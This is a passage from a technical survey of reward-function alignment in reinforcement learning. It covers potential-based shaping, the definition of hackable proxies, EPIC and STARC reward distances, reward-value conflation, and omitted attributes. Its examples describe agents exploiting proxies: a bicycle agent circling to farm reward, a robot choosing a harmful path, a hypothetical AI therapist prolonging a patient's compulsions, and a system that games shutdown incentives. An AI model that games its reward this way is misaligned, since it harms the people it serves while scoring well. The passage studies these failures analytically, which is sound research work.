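When there are several goals, each with its own reward function R₁, R₂, …, a single reward function can express an ordering of policies only if the ordering comes from a weighted sum of R₁, R₂, …. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out giving one goal absolute priority over another, maximising one goal subject to a minimum level of another, and judging a policy by the goal it serves worst. In the medicine example, if each patient's chance of treatment is a separate goal, a coin flip scores ½ on its worst goal and picking a patient scores 0. But under any single reward function, the flip scores the average of the two picks, so it can't score higher than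 both.

Risk aversion causes a similar problem. An agent that maximises expected reward prefers a 50% chance of 11 to a certain 5, but many people would not. Economists model risk aversion by applying a curved function to the total reward, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, no new Markov reward function can reproduce this curve across all possible trajectories. If the new function ranks every trajectory as the original did, its return must equal the original return multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

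In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If people judge a plan by its average total minus more than twice its variance, they prefer the second plan. But this plan requires the agent to remember the first reward, and a Markov reward function always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. The designer can fix this by adding the first reward to the state.

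Skalse and Abate call their third kind of task "modal", because it concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "always be able to return to the start". In any particular environment, some ordinary reward function gives the right ordering, since the designer can work out which states allow a return and penalise the rest. But no single reward function works in every environment, unless the modal condition makes no real difference. If somebody built a door between two rooms, the reward for being in one of them might have to change even though the room itself hadn't. So a reward function can be aligned with an interest in keeping options open if the designer knows the environment in detail, but in reinforcement learning the designer often doesn't.

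### A sensor that cannot tell Help from Harm

Real designers can reward only what they can measure. Suppose the reward for our robot with three choices comes from a camera that can detect whether the people in a room are lying still, but not whether they are asleep or unconscious. Help and Harm look the same, so every reward function that the designer can write gives them the same number, say 1. Let Off earn 0 and Windfall earn w. The returns are:

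- Careful: 1/(1 − γ)
- Grab: w + γ/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − w)

Both choices average a reward of 1 per step, so average optimality can't distinguish between them. Changing the number for Help and Harm doesn't solve this, because it raises or lowers both choices together. If alignment required every average-optimal policy to be good, no aligned reward function would exist.

Under Blackwell optimality, the one-off difference of 1 − w matters. If w is less than 1, Careful is the only Blackwell-optimal choice, so the reward function is aligned. If w = 1, the choices tie, and if w is greater than 1, the robot chooses Grab. An aligned reward function therefore exists for these interests even though the camera can't detect the harm, as long as it can detect something that happens before the harm. If Windfall also looked like Help, w would have to be 1 and no aligned reward function would exist.

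Turner's result that such ties are rare among randomly drawn reward functions doesn't help here, because the camera creates the tie in every function available to the designer. The solution also works only if every route to Harm passes through Windfall and the camera scores Help and Harm exactly equally. If the camera scored Harm at 1.01, a robot with an expected lifetime of more than 10,101 steps would choose Grab even if the designer set w to −100.

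The restriction depends on the information used to set the reward, which may differ from what the robot can observe. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to a designer who observes more than the agent and supplies the rewards from outside. A nurse who checked on the people in the room could give Help and Harm different rewards, which would remove the restriction.

### When people's wants change

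In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues replace the single R_H with a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" a person might be in. The AI's actions can move the person between these states. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal according to every reward function the person could come to have.

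In the paper's main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first showing has a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further showing at +100. If the AI adds up the rewards Bob assigns at the time of each step, showing him conspiracy theories gives a higher total than doing nothing in any interaction longer than two steps.

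A longer horizon makes this worse. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of cases, where the AI can change the person's wants once and permanently, it will do so if the horizon is long enough and the person's average reward is higher afterwards. The person's initial objection lowers the total reward only once. But a short horizon isn't safe either, because it may lead a system to show people clickbait that they later regret.

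They compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts, and find problems with all of them:

| What the AI maximises | Problem |
|---|---|
| Each step, judged by the person's wants at that step | Encourages the AI to make people easier to satisfy |
| Everything, judged by their final wants | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Everything, judged by their initial wants | Can lock people into wants they would have outgrown |
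| Everything, judged by the wants they would have had without the AI | Can't help people improve on those wants |
| Each step as in the first row, but with no influence on wants allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| The next step only | Clickbait, and less capable systems |
| Everything, judged by one "correct" set of wants | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| Only changes that every possible set of wants accepts | Often permits only inaction |

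Even judging an AI by people's initial wants doesn't remove its incentive to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An AI that serves his initial wants will push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though each step as a poet scores −10 by his later wants.

The last row of the table is closest to the definition of alignment we have been using. It requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person could have. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies. If we require a policy to be strictly better than a baseline of inaction according to every one of these reward functions, nothing qualifies, so Bob's interests aren't alignable.

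The designer can express any of the first seven objectives, or a different one, as a reward function by including Bob's cognitive state (and, if necessary, the history) in the state of the MDP. But the mathematics doesn't determine which objective to choose. Carroll and colleagues observe that the same numbers can be given a different story in which the influence may seem desirable. For example, many people would approve if the AI were persuading Bob to take up exercise, which he dreaded at first and then loved.

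### When people disagree

Using a single R_H also means assuming that somebody has already combined the interests of everyone affected. A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives a reason to combine them with a weighted sum. If the group's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate describe their result about several goals as a reinforcement-learning analogue of this theorem.

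The weights are hard to choose, because multiplying all of one person's rewards by ten leaves that person's preferences unchanged but makes those rewards count ten times as much in the sum. A weighted sum can also be positive when one person loses. Suppose Help is worth 3 per step to Ann and −1 to Ben. With equal weights of ½, R_H is still 1 at Help, so a reward function that leads to Careful counts as aligned, although Ben would be better off if nobody had switched the robot on.

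Counting votes instead of adding utilities can leave nothing for a reward function to represent. Suppose three people rank a library, a park and a pool as follows:

- Ann: library, park, pool
- Ben: park, pool, library
- Cara: pool, library, park

Even when each person's preferences are transitive, the majority's may not be. For example, two out of three people may prefer the library to the park, two out of three the park to the pool, and two out of three the pool to the library. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses pooled preferences with exactly these proportions to show that no scalar reward can fit all three comparisons, because the library would need a higher reward than itself.

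Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study how to combine preferences when an AI repeatedly chooses between two options. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the outcome. They describe a system by its "impact", a list of how much more or less of each feature it delivers on average than random choice would. ("Impact alignment" uses the word in a different sense, and the baseline here is random choice rather than never switching the system on.) Each person's welfare is linear in this list, so finding the system with the highest total welfare becomes a linear optimisation problem over a convex shape with flat faces.

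They also derive methods that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group, with protection of the worst-off person as a special case. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result that a single reward function can't express such goals, because the systems studied by Wojtowicz and colleagues choose the higher-scoring option with a probability that rises with the difference in scores, rather than every time. They can therefore reach compromises in the interior of the shape. Multiplying all the scores by a larger and larger number generally moves the system towards a corner, where it always picks the option with the higher score. In the medicine example, equal scores for the two patients would make such a system choose between them by a fair draw, but an agent that maximised the same scores could pick the same patient every time.

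## Which reward functions can safely stand in for the true one?

Even when people's interests fit into a single R_H, the function the designer writes down will usually differ from it. Some changes to R_H are harmless, such as multiplying it by a positive number or adding the same constant in every state. A much larger family of harmless changes comes from giving an agent hints.

### Potential-based shaping

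Learning is slow when rewards are rare, so designers often add small rewards for progress, which researchers call shaping. Shaping can easily go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal, but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and earned the reward again each time it rode towards the goal.

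Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of hint that avoids this. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Then, for every move from a state s to a state s′, add the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A cyclist who gains potential by approaching the goal now gives it back by riding away. Over a whole run, the extra return is

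[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on down the line. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, and its first term goes to 0 as T grows. Every policy's return therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever the policy does, so the whole ranking survives in every environment. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any added reward that doesn't have this form will change the optimal policies for some reward function and some transition probabilities. (Adding a constant c does have this form, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.)

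A shaped function can look nothing like the original. Klassen points out that the optimal value V_opt would make a very good potential because it makes learning easy. For our robot with R_H and γ = 0.9, V_opt is 10 at the start and at Help, −10 at Windfall and Harm, and 0 at Off. The shaped reward is −19 for moving from the start to Windfall, −10 for moving to Off, and 0 for every other move the robot can make, including each step in Harm. Careful, Stop and Grab now return 0, −10 and −19 instead of 10, 0 and −9. At γ = 0.9 this function is exactly as good as R_H, though a reader might think it was broken because it gives no penalty for staying in Harm.

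### Shaping with the wrong discount factor

The terms cancel only if the γ in F is the agent's own. Suppose the designer uses γ₀ in F, but the agent discounts at γ. The extra return is then

−Φ(s₀) + (γ₀ − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

which has the same effect on the ranking as adding (γ₀ − γ)Φ(s) to the reward of each state s.

This can lead the robot to choose harm. Suppose a designer wants to keep the robot away from Harm, so they give Harm a potential of −30 and every other state a potential of 0, with γ₀ = 0.9. The move from Windfall to Harm now earns −1 − 27 = −28, and each later step in Harm earns −1 − 27 + 30 = 2. At γ = 0.9, Grab still returns −9. But at γ = 0.99 it returns about 168, compared with 100 for Careful, so the robot chooses Grab, accepting one large penalty and then collecting 2 per step forever. The shaped function ranks policies exactly as R_H does at γ = 0.9,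 but its Blackwell-optimal policy is Grab, so it isn't aligned.

Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, show that if the designer leaves γ out and uses F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), every policy's long-run average reward stays the same. Over T steps the added rewards sum to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and this sum divided by T goes to 0 as T grows.

For Blackwell optimality we also need to know what happens to one-off gains and losses. Setting γ₀ = 1 in the formula above gives an extra return of

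−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The sum in brackets is the return that the policy would earn if Φ were its reward function. By the earlier expansion into average and bias, this is the long-run average of Φ divided by 1 − γ, plus terms that stay bounded. After we multiply by 1 − γ, only the average survives the limit, so as γ → 1 the extra return tends to

(long-run average of Φ under the policy) − Φ(s₀)

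All policies have the same starting potential, but their average potential can differ. Two policies with different average rewards keep their order. If their average rewards are equal, a policy that spends its time in high-potential states can rank above one that was previously ahead.

In the example of the robot with the camera, a reward function that gives 1 at Help and Harm and 0 at Windfall and Off is aligned only because Careful has a one-off lead of 1 over Grab. Adding undiscounted shaping with a potential of 2 at Harm and 0 elsewhere gives Grab an extra 2 on entering Harm, which puts it ahead of Careful at every γ above ½. The reward function is then no longer aligned, although no policy's average reward has changed.

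Applying undiscounted shaping to R_H itself is less risky. The new Blackwell-optimal policies are still average optimal for R_H, so if the best average reward beats the baseline, these policies will too for sufficiently patient people. But the one-off losses can be arbitrarily large, so people might have to be very patient.

### Hackable pairs of reward functions

Shaping with the right discount factor is safe because it preserves every comparison between policies. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set a strict standard for whether a proxy that changes some comparisons can still be safe to optimise. They call a pair of reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the return under one function and lower it under the other. They consider every pair of policies because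 training produces a sequence of policies whose proxy return tends to rise, and nobody can predict which policies will be in the sequence.

In one example, people value a clean attic, a clean bedroom and a clean kitchen at 1 each. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since a robot could raise its proxy return by cleaning the attic instead of the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, because the kitchen, which the proxy omits, is worth no more than either room it includes.

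But if the robot can act at random, even the second proxy is hackable. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else has an expected return of 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward function. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen gets 0 under the proxy but 1 under the true function.

This holds beyond the example. A policy's return is linear in its visit counts, which are the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function as an arrow pointing in the direction in which the return rises fastest.

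Suppose the set of policies contains an open set. Roughly, this means we can start from some policy in the set and adjust all its action probabilities slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. Skalse and colleagues prove that the corresponding points can then move in every direction open to any policy in that environment. If two arrows differ in direction, some small step goes partly along one and partly against the other, which raises one return and lowers the other. Two reward functions can avoid this only if their arrows point the same way, so that they rank all policies identically, or if one arrow has zero length, which means its function is trivial and gives every policy the same return.

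So a non-trivial proxy is unhackable over any such set of policies only if it is equivalent to R_H. Considering only policies whose proxy return is within any fixed margin of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't help, because each of these sets still contains an open set.

More proxies are safe when the set of policies is finite, such as the set of all deterministic policies. If we gradually change R_H until two policies swap places in its ranking, they must tie at some point. If no other pair has swapped by then, the changed reward function is a proxy that is neither equivalent to R_H nor hackable. Our robot has three deterministic policies, which R_H ranks from best to worst as Careful, Stop, Grab. Raising the reward at Harm from −1 to 0 makes Grab tie with Stop without reversing any comparison.

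Skalse and colleagues stated that every finite set of policies has such a proxy if at least two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the visit counts not all lie on one line. If the robot could choose only Careful or Stop, for instance, a reward function that ranked Careful higher would agree with R_H, one that ranked Stop higher would reverse it, and one that ranked them equally would be trivial.

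The extra room can also be very small. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, which can be ranked without ties in 24 ways. Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce only 12 of these rankings. In each of the 12, a designer can make only one pair of policies equal without making all four equal.

The 2026 paper also considers agents that have the right reward function but the wrong model of their environment, like the earlier robot that maximised R_H but believed that Grab led to Help. The argument about arrows doesn't carry over directly, because returns aren't linear in the transition probabilities. Returns are still rational functions of the policy, so the proof compares their slopes instead. Over an open set of policies, a wrong model must reverse the order of some pair of them unless it gives all policies the same return or ranks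 them exactly as the true model does. The theorem about hackable rewards follows as a special case. For finite sets of policies, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy don't guarantee a safe model. The paper therefore introduces a looser requirement, with a tolerance ε, and derives how far ahead an agent can plan while still satisfying it.

### A proxy can be hackable and still aligned

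At γ = 0.99, moving from Stop to Grab raises the return under Proxy A from 0 to 10 but lowers it under R_H from 0 to −99. Proxy A is therefore hackable, even if we allow only deterministic policies. But it is also aligned, because Careful has a higher return than Stop or Grab and is the only Blackwell-optimal policy.

Alignment under the Blackwell-based definition depends only on what a perfect, patient optimiser ends up doing, while hackability depends on every step that training might take along the way. If a robot begins by choosing Stop and discovers Grab before Careful, switching to Grab will raise its proxy return but make it much worse for people. If training ends at that point, the robot will still choose Grab, even though Proxy A is aligned.

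On the other hand, hackability does not distinguish large harms from small ones. Suppose one robot chooses Careful 99% of the time and Grab 1% of the time, so it scores 99.1 under Proxy A and 98.01 under R_H. Another chooses Careful 99.05% of the time and Stop otherwise, so it scores 99.05 under both. The two functions rank the robots in opposite orders, which is enough to make the pair of functions hackable, even though both robots are nearly as good for people as a robot can be.

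Unhackable proxies needn't be aligned either. The all-zero function is unhackable with respect to any R_H. A less trivial example gives 1 to Help and Off and 0 to Windfall and Harm. It doesn't reverse any comparison between the three deterministic policies, but it makes Stop optimal, and Stop is no better than the baseline.

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable if some policy has a low proxy return and does a great deal of good, even if optimisation is unlikely to reach that policy. For example, they say an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They still conclude that reward functions learned from data are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

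*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition for proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the condition, such a proxy is hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. If the reference policy is the baseline, this is close to saying that the proxy isn't aligned at the discount factor in use. That seems a more useful test if the designer trusts the optimiser, but a less useful one if they expect training to stop early.

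### Measuring the distance from R_H

Since almost every proxy is hackable, it would help to know how far a given proxy is from R_H and how much damage the difference could do. We can't learn this by subtracting one function from the other. A million times R_H is equivalent to R_H, even though the difference between them is large. A millionth of R_H is almost identical to its own negative, but the two rank policies in opposite orders.

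We could instead train an agent on the proxy and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this tests the proxy in only one environment. Suppose people like state A best, then B, then C, but the proxy ranks A first, then C, then B. An agent trained on the proxy will go to A, as it should, but if A is out of reach, it will go to C rather than B.

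They propose a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first replaces each reward function with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. Any shaping cancels out of this expression, so functions that differ only by shaping have the same standard version. The next step is to draw transitions from a "coverage distribution", which the researcher chooses, and calculate the correlation ρ between the two standard versions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for exact opposites.

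When rewards depend only on the state that the agent enters, as in our example, the standard version is the reward minus its average. With equal weight on all five states and a reward of 0 at the start, Proxy A is at a distance of 0.68 from R_H and Proxy B is at 0.71. These distances are almost the same, even though a patient robot is good for people with one proxy and terrible with the other.

What does a small EPIC distance guarantee? If an agent follows the optimal policy for the proxy, its regret under R_H is at most

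16 · K · ‖R_H‖ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_H‖ measures the typical size of the rewards and K allows for transitions that the optimal policies make more often than the coverage distribution does. This bound holds even in environments that nobody has tested, which is a considerable strength. But it is loose. For our robot at γ = 0.99, with uniform coverage, the general formula for K allows values up to 75, and the number multiplying the distance is then above 75,000. Careful beats Stop by 100, so the distance would have to be about 0.001 before the bound ruled out a policy as bad as Stop.

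EPIC also gives no lower bound on regret. Gleave and colleagues explain that no distance can give one that holds in every environment, because where actions have no effect, all policies are equally good and regret is always zero. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) includes the environment's transitions in the calculation but does not prove a regret bound.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, construct a family of distances that do have both bounds, by fixing the environment and the discount factor. They start from an exact result: two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by positive scaling, shaping and one further kind of change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. A STARC distance removes all of these differences and measures what is left:

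1. Pick any reference policy and replace each reward with the expected advantage of taking that action once, and then following the reference policy, over following it from the outset.
2. Divide by a measure of overall size, such as the gap between the best and worst returns.
3. Measure the distance between the results, for example by adding up the absolute differences.

With Stop as the robot's reference policy, step 1 gives the return of each choice minus the return of Stop. At γ = 0.999, the results are:

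| | Careful | Grab | Stop | Distance from R_H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R_H | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy A | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Proxy B | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 1.99 |

The largest possible distance from R_H here is 2, which is the distance between R_H and its negative. So STARC distances clearly separate the two proxies, and B is almost as far from R_H as a function that rewards the exact opposite of what people want.

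The upper bound on regret has a short proof in this example. Let u and v be the rows of the table for R_H and a proxy. Suppose a robot changes its choice probabilities from p to q, and this doesn't lower its proxy return. Then v · (p − q) is at most 0, so people's loss satisfies

u · (p − q) ≤ (u − v) · (p − q) ≤ distance from R_H

The last step holds because no probability can change by more than 1. The loss is measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst returns under R_H, and Careful beats Stop by slightly more than half that gap. A perfect optimiser of any proxy within 0.5 of R_H is therefore sure to beat the baseline.

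Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance gives an upper bound like this one, up to a constant factor. They also prove a lower bound: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least a constant multiple of the distance. Any other distance with both bounds must agree with theirs up to constant factors, so there is little room for improvement in this respect.

However, the bounds concern the worst pair of policies, and the optimal policy may do much better. Proxy A's distance of 1.01 is too large to guarantee anything, although its optimal policy at γ = 0.999 is the best possible. The distance is large because a robot that moved from Stop to Grab would raise its proxy return but lower people's return by half of the available range. At γ = 0.8, Proxy B is still farther from R_H than Proxy A (1.70 compared with 1.50), but the robot with Proxy A is the one that chooses Grab.

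In experiments on small random MDPs, Skalse and colleagues tested 49,152 pairs of reward functions and found that a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the regret of optimal policies, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Larger environments require estimates from samples, and these were much less accurate. In a simulation of a robot arm, the distance between the true reward function and a shaped copy of it should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates for a random function and for the negative of the true one were 1.38 and 1.71. These estimates rank the three functions correctly, so a designer could use estimates like these to choose between proxies, but not to check that a proxy is within 0.5 of R_H.

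*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) builds on EPIC to handle cases where only a few of the conceivable transitions are present. All these distances still require R_H, or something close to it, for comparison. Gleave and colleagues suggest querying the true reward function a limited number of times and fitting an approximation to the answers. If the approximation is within ε of R_H, a proxy's distance from the approximation differs from its distance from R_H by at most ε. But someone has to establish ε, and in the robot example it would have to be smaller than about 0.001, the distance at which EPIC's guarantee becomes useful.

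## How small an error in the reward function can cause serious harm?

A small error in a reward function can do a lot of damage if it is in the reward for a state where the agent can stay. Proxy B had one such error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a common way to introduce these errors, which is to reward things that people want only because they lead to something else. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them to be healthy. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she likes them will cook more vegetables when it could have looked for healthier ice cream.

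### Conflating reward and value

Let V(s) be the relative value of a state: the total reward that the best policy collects from there, counted relative to its long-run average. A state can have a low reward and a high value, like a dentist's chair. A proxy "conflates" reward and value if, apart from positive scaling and an added constant, it equals

(1 − β) · R_H + β · V

for some β above 0 and at most 1. The number β is the degree of conflation.

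The paper's example has three states, which we can call Common, Means and Goal, with rewards of 0, −1 and M under R_H. In Common and Means, the agent can stay or move. Moving from Common reaches Means with a small probability ε, and otherwise the agent remains in Common. Moving from Means always reaches Goal, and Goal always leads back to Common. An agent that keeps moving earns people an average of

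ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

per step. An agent that goes to Means and stays there earns −1 per step, which is the lowest average that any policy can get.

Now let the agent maximise a proxy that gives Means a positive reward. If it stays at Means, it collects that reward at every step. If it moves on, it collects a large reward once and then waits in Common for about 1/ε steps. When ε is small, a modest reward at Means is therefore enough to keep it there. Some algebra gives the degree of conflation at which this happens:

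| M | ε | Best average under R_H | Agent stays at Means if β is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.083 | 64% |
| 20 | 1/15 | 1.12 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.2% |

The paper proves the general result that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy with the highest average proxy reward earns people −1 per step. Blackwell-optimal policies are also average optimal, so they do the same. If the world would have remained in Common without the agent, the proxy isn't aligned.

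We can see why a slight tilt in the reward function matters so much by plotting each policy as a point that shows how it divides its time between the three states. No policy can spend much time at Goal, so the points form a wide, very flat triangle. The policy that always moves is at the low peak, and the policy that stays at Means is at one end of the base. Maximising a reward function selects the point farthest in that function's direction. R_H points almost straight up because M is so large, but the triangle is so flat that tilting R_H slightly towards Means changes the selected policy from the one that always moves to the one that stays at Means.

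Whether the error is small depends on how we measure it. In the last row of the table, the proxy only has to raise the reward for Means from −1 to about 1, on a scale that runs up to 1,000. But no policy in that environment earns people more than about 1 per step, so an error of 2 in a state where the agent can stay is as large as the gap between the best and worst policies. Under a distance that compares returns, such as STARC, this proxy would be far from the true reward.

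A designer can use a state's value as a shaping potential without causing harm, because the shaping term subtracts that value when the agent leaves the state. But a proxy that conflates reward and value rewards the agent again for every step it spends in the same state.

The paper suggests the problem will arise wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding states are easy to stay in. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Agents that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained on learned rewards in 2018 stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. A hypothetical AI therapist might get a patient with obsessive compulsive disorder to resist a compulsion for a minute, again and again, because a cured patient would provide no more reward. And if people want a system to shut down, a proxy that rewards steps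 towards shutdown gives it a reason to keep taking them without ever finishing.

These are illustrations, and the theorem covers only the three-state example. The paper also says that its definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact mixture of R_H and V.

### How reward learning produces this error

Designers often learn a reward function by showing people pairs of short clips of behaviour and asking which they prefer. The standard method assumes that the probability of choosing the first clip is

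σ(total reward in the first clip − total reward in the second)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and it looks for the rewards that best fit the choices. But people also think about what will happen after a clip ends. Suppose they score a clip by the rewards along the way plus the value V of its last state. If two one-step clips start in the same state s₀ and end in s and s′, the difference between their scores is

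[R_H(s₀) + V(s)] − [R_H(s₀) + V(s′)] = V(s) − V(s′)

The standard method attributes this difference to R(s) − R(s′). With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, it learns a reward function equal to V plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

With ε = 0.1 and M = 2, the learned rewards are 0 for Common, 0.83 for Means and 1.92 for Goal, up to a constant. Staying at Means earns 0.83 per step by this measure, and always moving earns only 0.23. The agent stays, and people get −1 per step when they could have had about 0.083. The paper proves that this happens for every ε between 0 and 1 if

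M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

which is about 1.12 at ε = 0.1. So when the conflation is complete, the environment doesn't need to be extreme. With longer clips the standard method learns some mixture of reward and value instead. The calculation also assumes that people judge a clip by what the best policy would do next, which is a lot to ask of someone watching a robot.

### Separating goals from beliefs

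An obvious remedy is to include people's expectations in the model of how they choose. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, score each clip by its "bootstrapped return":

sum of the rewards in the clip + V(last state)

Here V is whatever the person believes about the future, right or wrong, and the method learns the reward function and V together. In chess, a player may usually prefer clips in which their side captures the queen. Because the player expects the capture to help win the game, the method can attribute this preference to V and give the capture itself no reward.

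An earlier proposal, cumulative advantage, scores each action in a clip by how far it falls short of the best available action. This works if the person understands the environment. But suppose someone wants a robot on a grid to reach some treasure quickly, and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure. They will prefer clips in which the robot goes left. If the learning algorithm has a correct model of the grid, and treats the person as having the same model, it will infer that the person values being at the left edge.

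Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem assumes two axioms. First, some reward function expresses the person's preferences between whole infinite futures, comparing long-run averages first and then one-off gains and losses. Second, the person judges clips consistently with those preferences. They imagine a policy and an environment that continue each clip, and prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer its imagined continuation. In this imagined world, the long-run share of time spent in each state must not depend on where the clip ended.

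Under these axioms, some pair of a reward function and a V reproduces all the person's choices between clips. More usefully, the reward function in *any* such pair also expresses their preferences between infinite futures. This holds even if the imagined future is completely wrong, because that future only adds the same constant to each learned reward.

The result depends heavily on the condition on long-run shares of time, which excludes anyone who correctly believes that some outcomes are permanent. Take a person who knows that our robot never leaves Help or Harm unless the clip shows it doing so. They would prefer a clip that ends in Help after any number of steps in Harm, even a million, to a clip that just ends in Harm, because only the first has a good future. But each step in Harm has to lower the total reward, so no finite V(Help) can make up for every possible number of steps. The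 theorem therefore doesn't cover a well-informed person's judgments about irreversible harm, which are the ones a designer would most like to learn from.

The theorem also assumes that the reward depends on states the person can observe. It describes what could be learned from unlimited data, so Marklund and Van Roy ran simulations to see how much data the method needs. Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid, but one of them believed that the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when V was larger, and faster when both clips ended in the same state, since V then cancels.

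An error of 0.1 may be small enough for that grid. But in the last row of the earlier table, an error of about 0.002 on the same scale, in a single state, caused the worst possible outcome. A better model of human choice removes a systematic cause of conflation, but the remaining error can still matter in environments like the one in that row.

### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy can also do harm by ignoring something people care about. In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled human value as a combination of attributes of the world and found conditions under which every proxy that omits one of those attributes leads to catastrophe.

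Suppose an agent divides a restaurant's budget of 100 between the number of meals, m, and their quality, q, with at least 1 going to each. The owner's true value is m × q, but the proxy rewards only m. Without the agent, the restaurant spends 40 on each and leaves 20 unspent, for a true value of 1,600.

| Spending on number (m) | Spending on quality (q) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
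| 60 | 40 | 2,400 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |

At first the agent uses the unspent money, and the owner is better off. After that it can raise m only by taking money from q, and once m passes 80 the restaurant is worse off than it was without the agent. The harm occurs because m and q compete for a limited budget. If quality had a separate budget that the agent couldn't touch, leaving it out of the proxy would do no harm.

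The philosopher Sven Neth objected in 2026 that this kind of model considers only proxies that ignore an attribute completely. A more reasonable proxy might include everything people care about but get the balance wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues study such proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). They assume that the proxy, like the true value, increases with every attribute, and that the attributes can't grow without limit. They prove that some proxy of this kind drives true value down to a given level if and only if an outcome that bad exists on the Pareto frontier, where improving one attribute requires reducing another.

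In the restaurant, the frontier consists of every way to spend the full budget, and its worst points have a true value of 99. The proxy 2m + q counts both attributes but still leads the agent to spend 99 on number and 1 on quality. The proxy m² × q also overweights number, but it leads the agent to spend about 67 on number and 33 on quality, for a true value of about 2,222. Both proxies meet the theorem's requirement, which allows any increasing function. The theorem is pessimistic because these include functions like 2m + q, which never make the agent compromise between number and quality. A designer who also knew that the value of each attribute diminishes quickly could rule out many such functions.

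### Right almost everywhere

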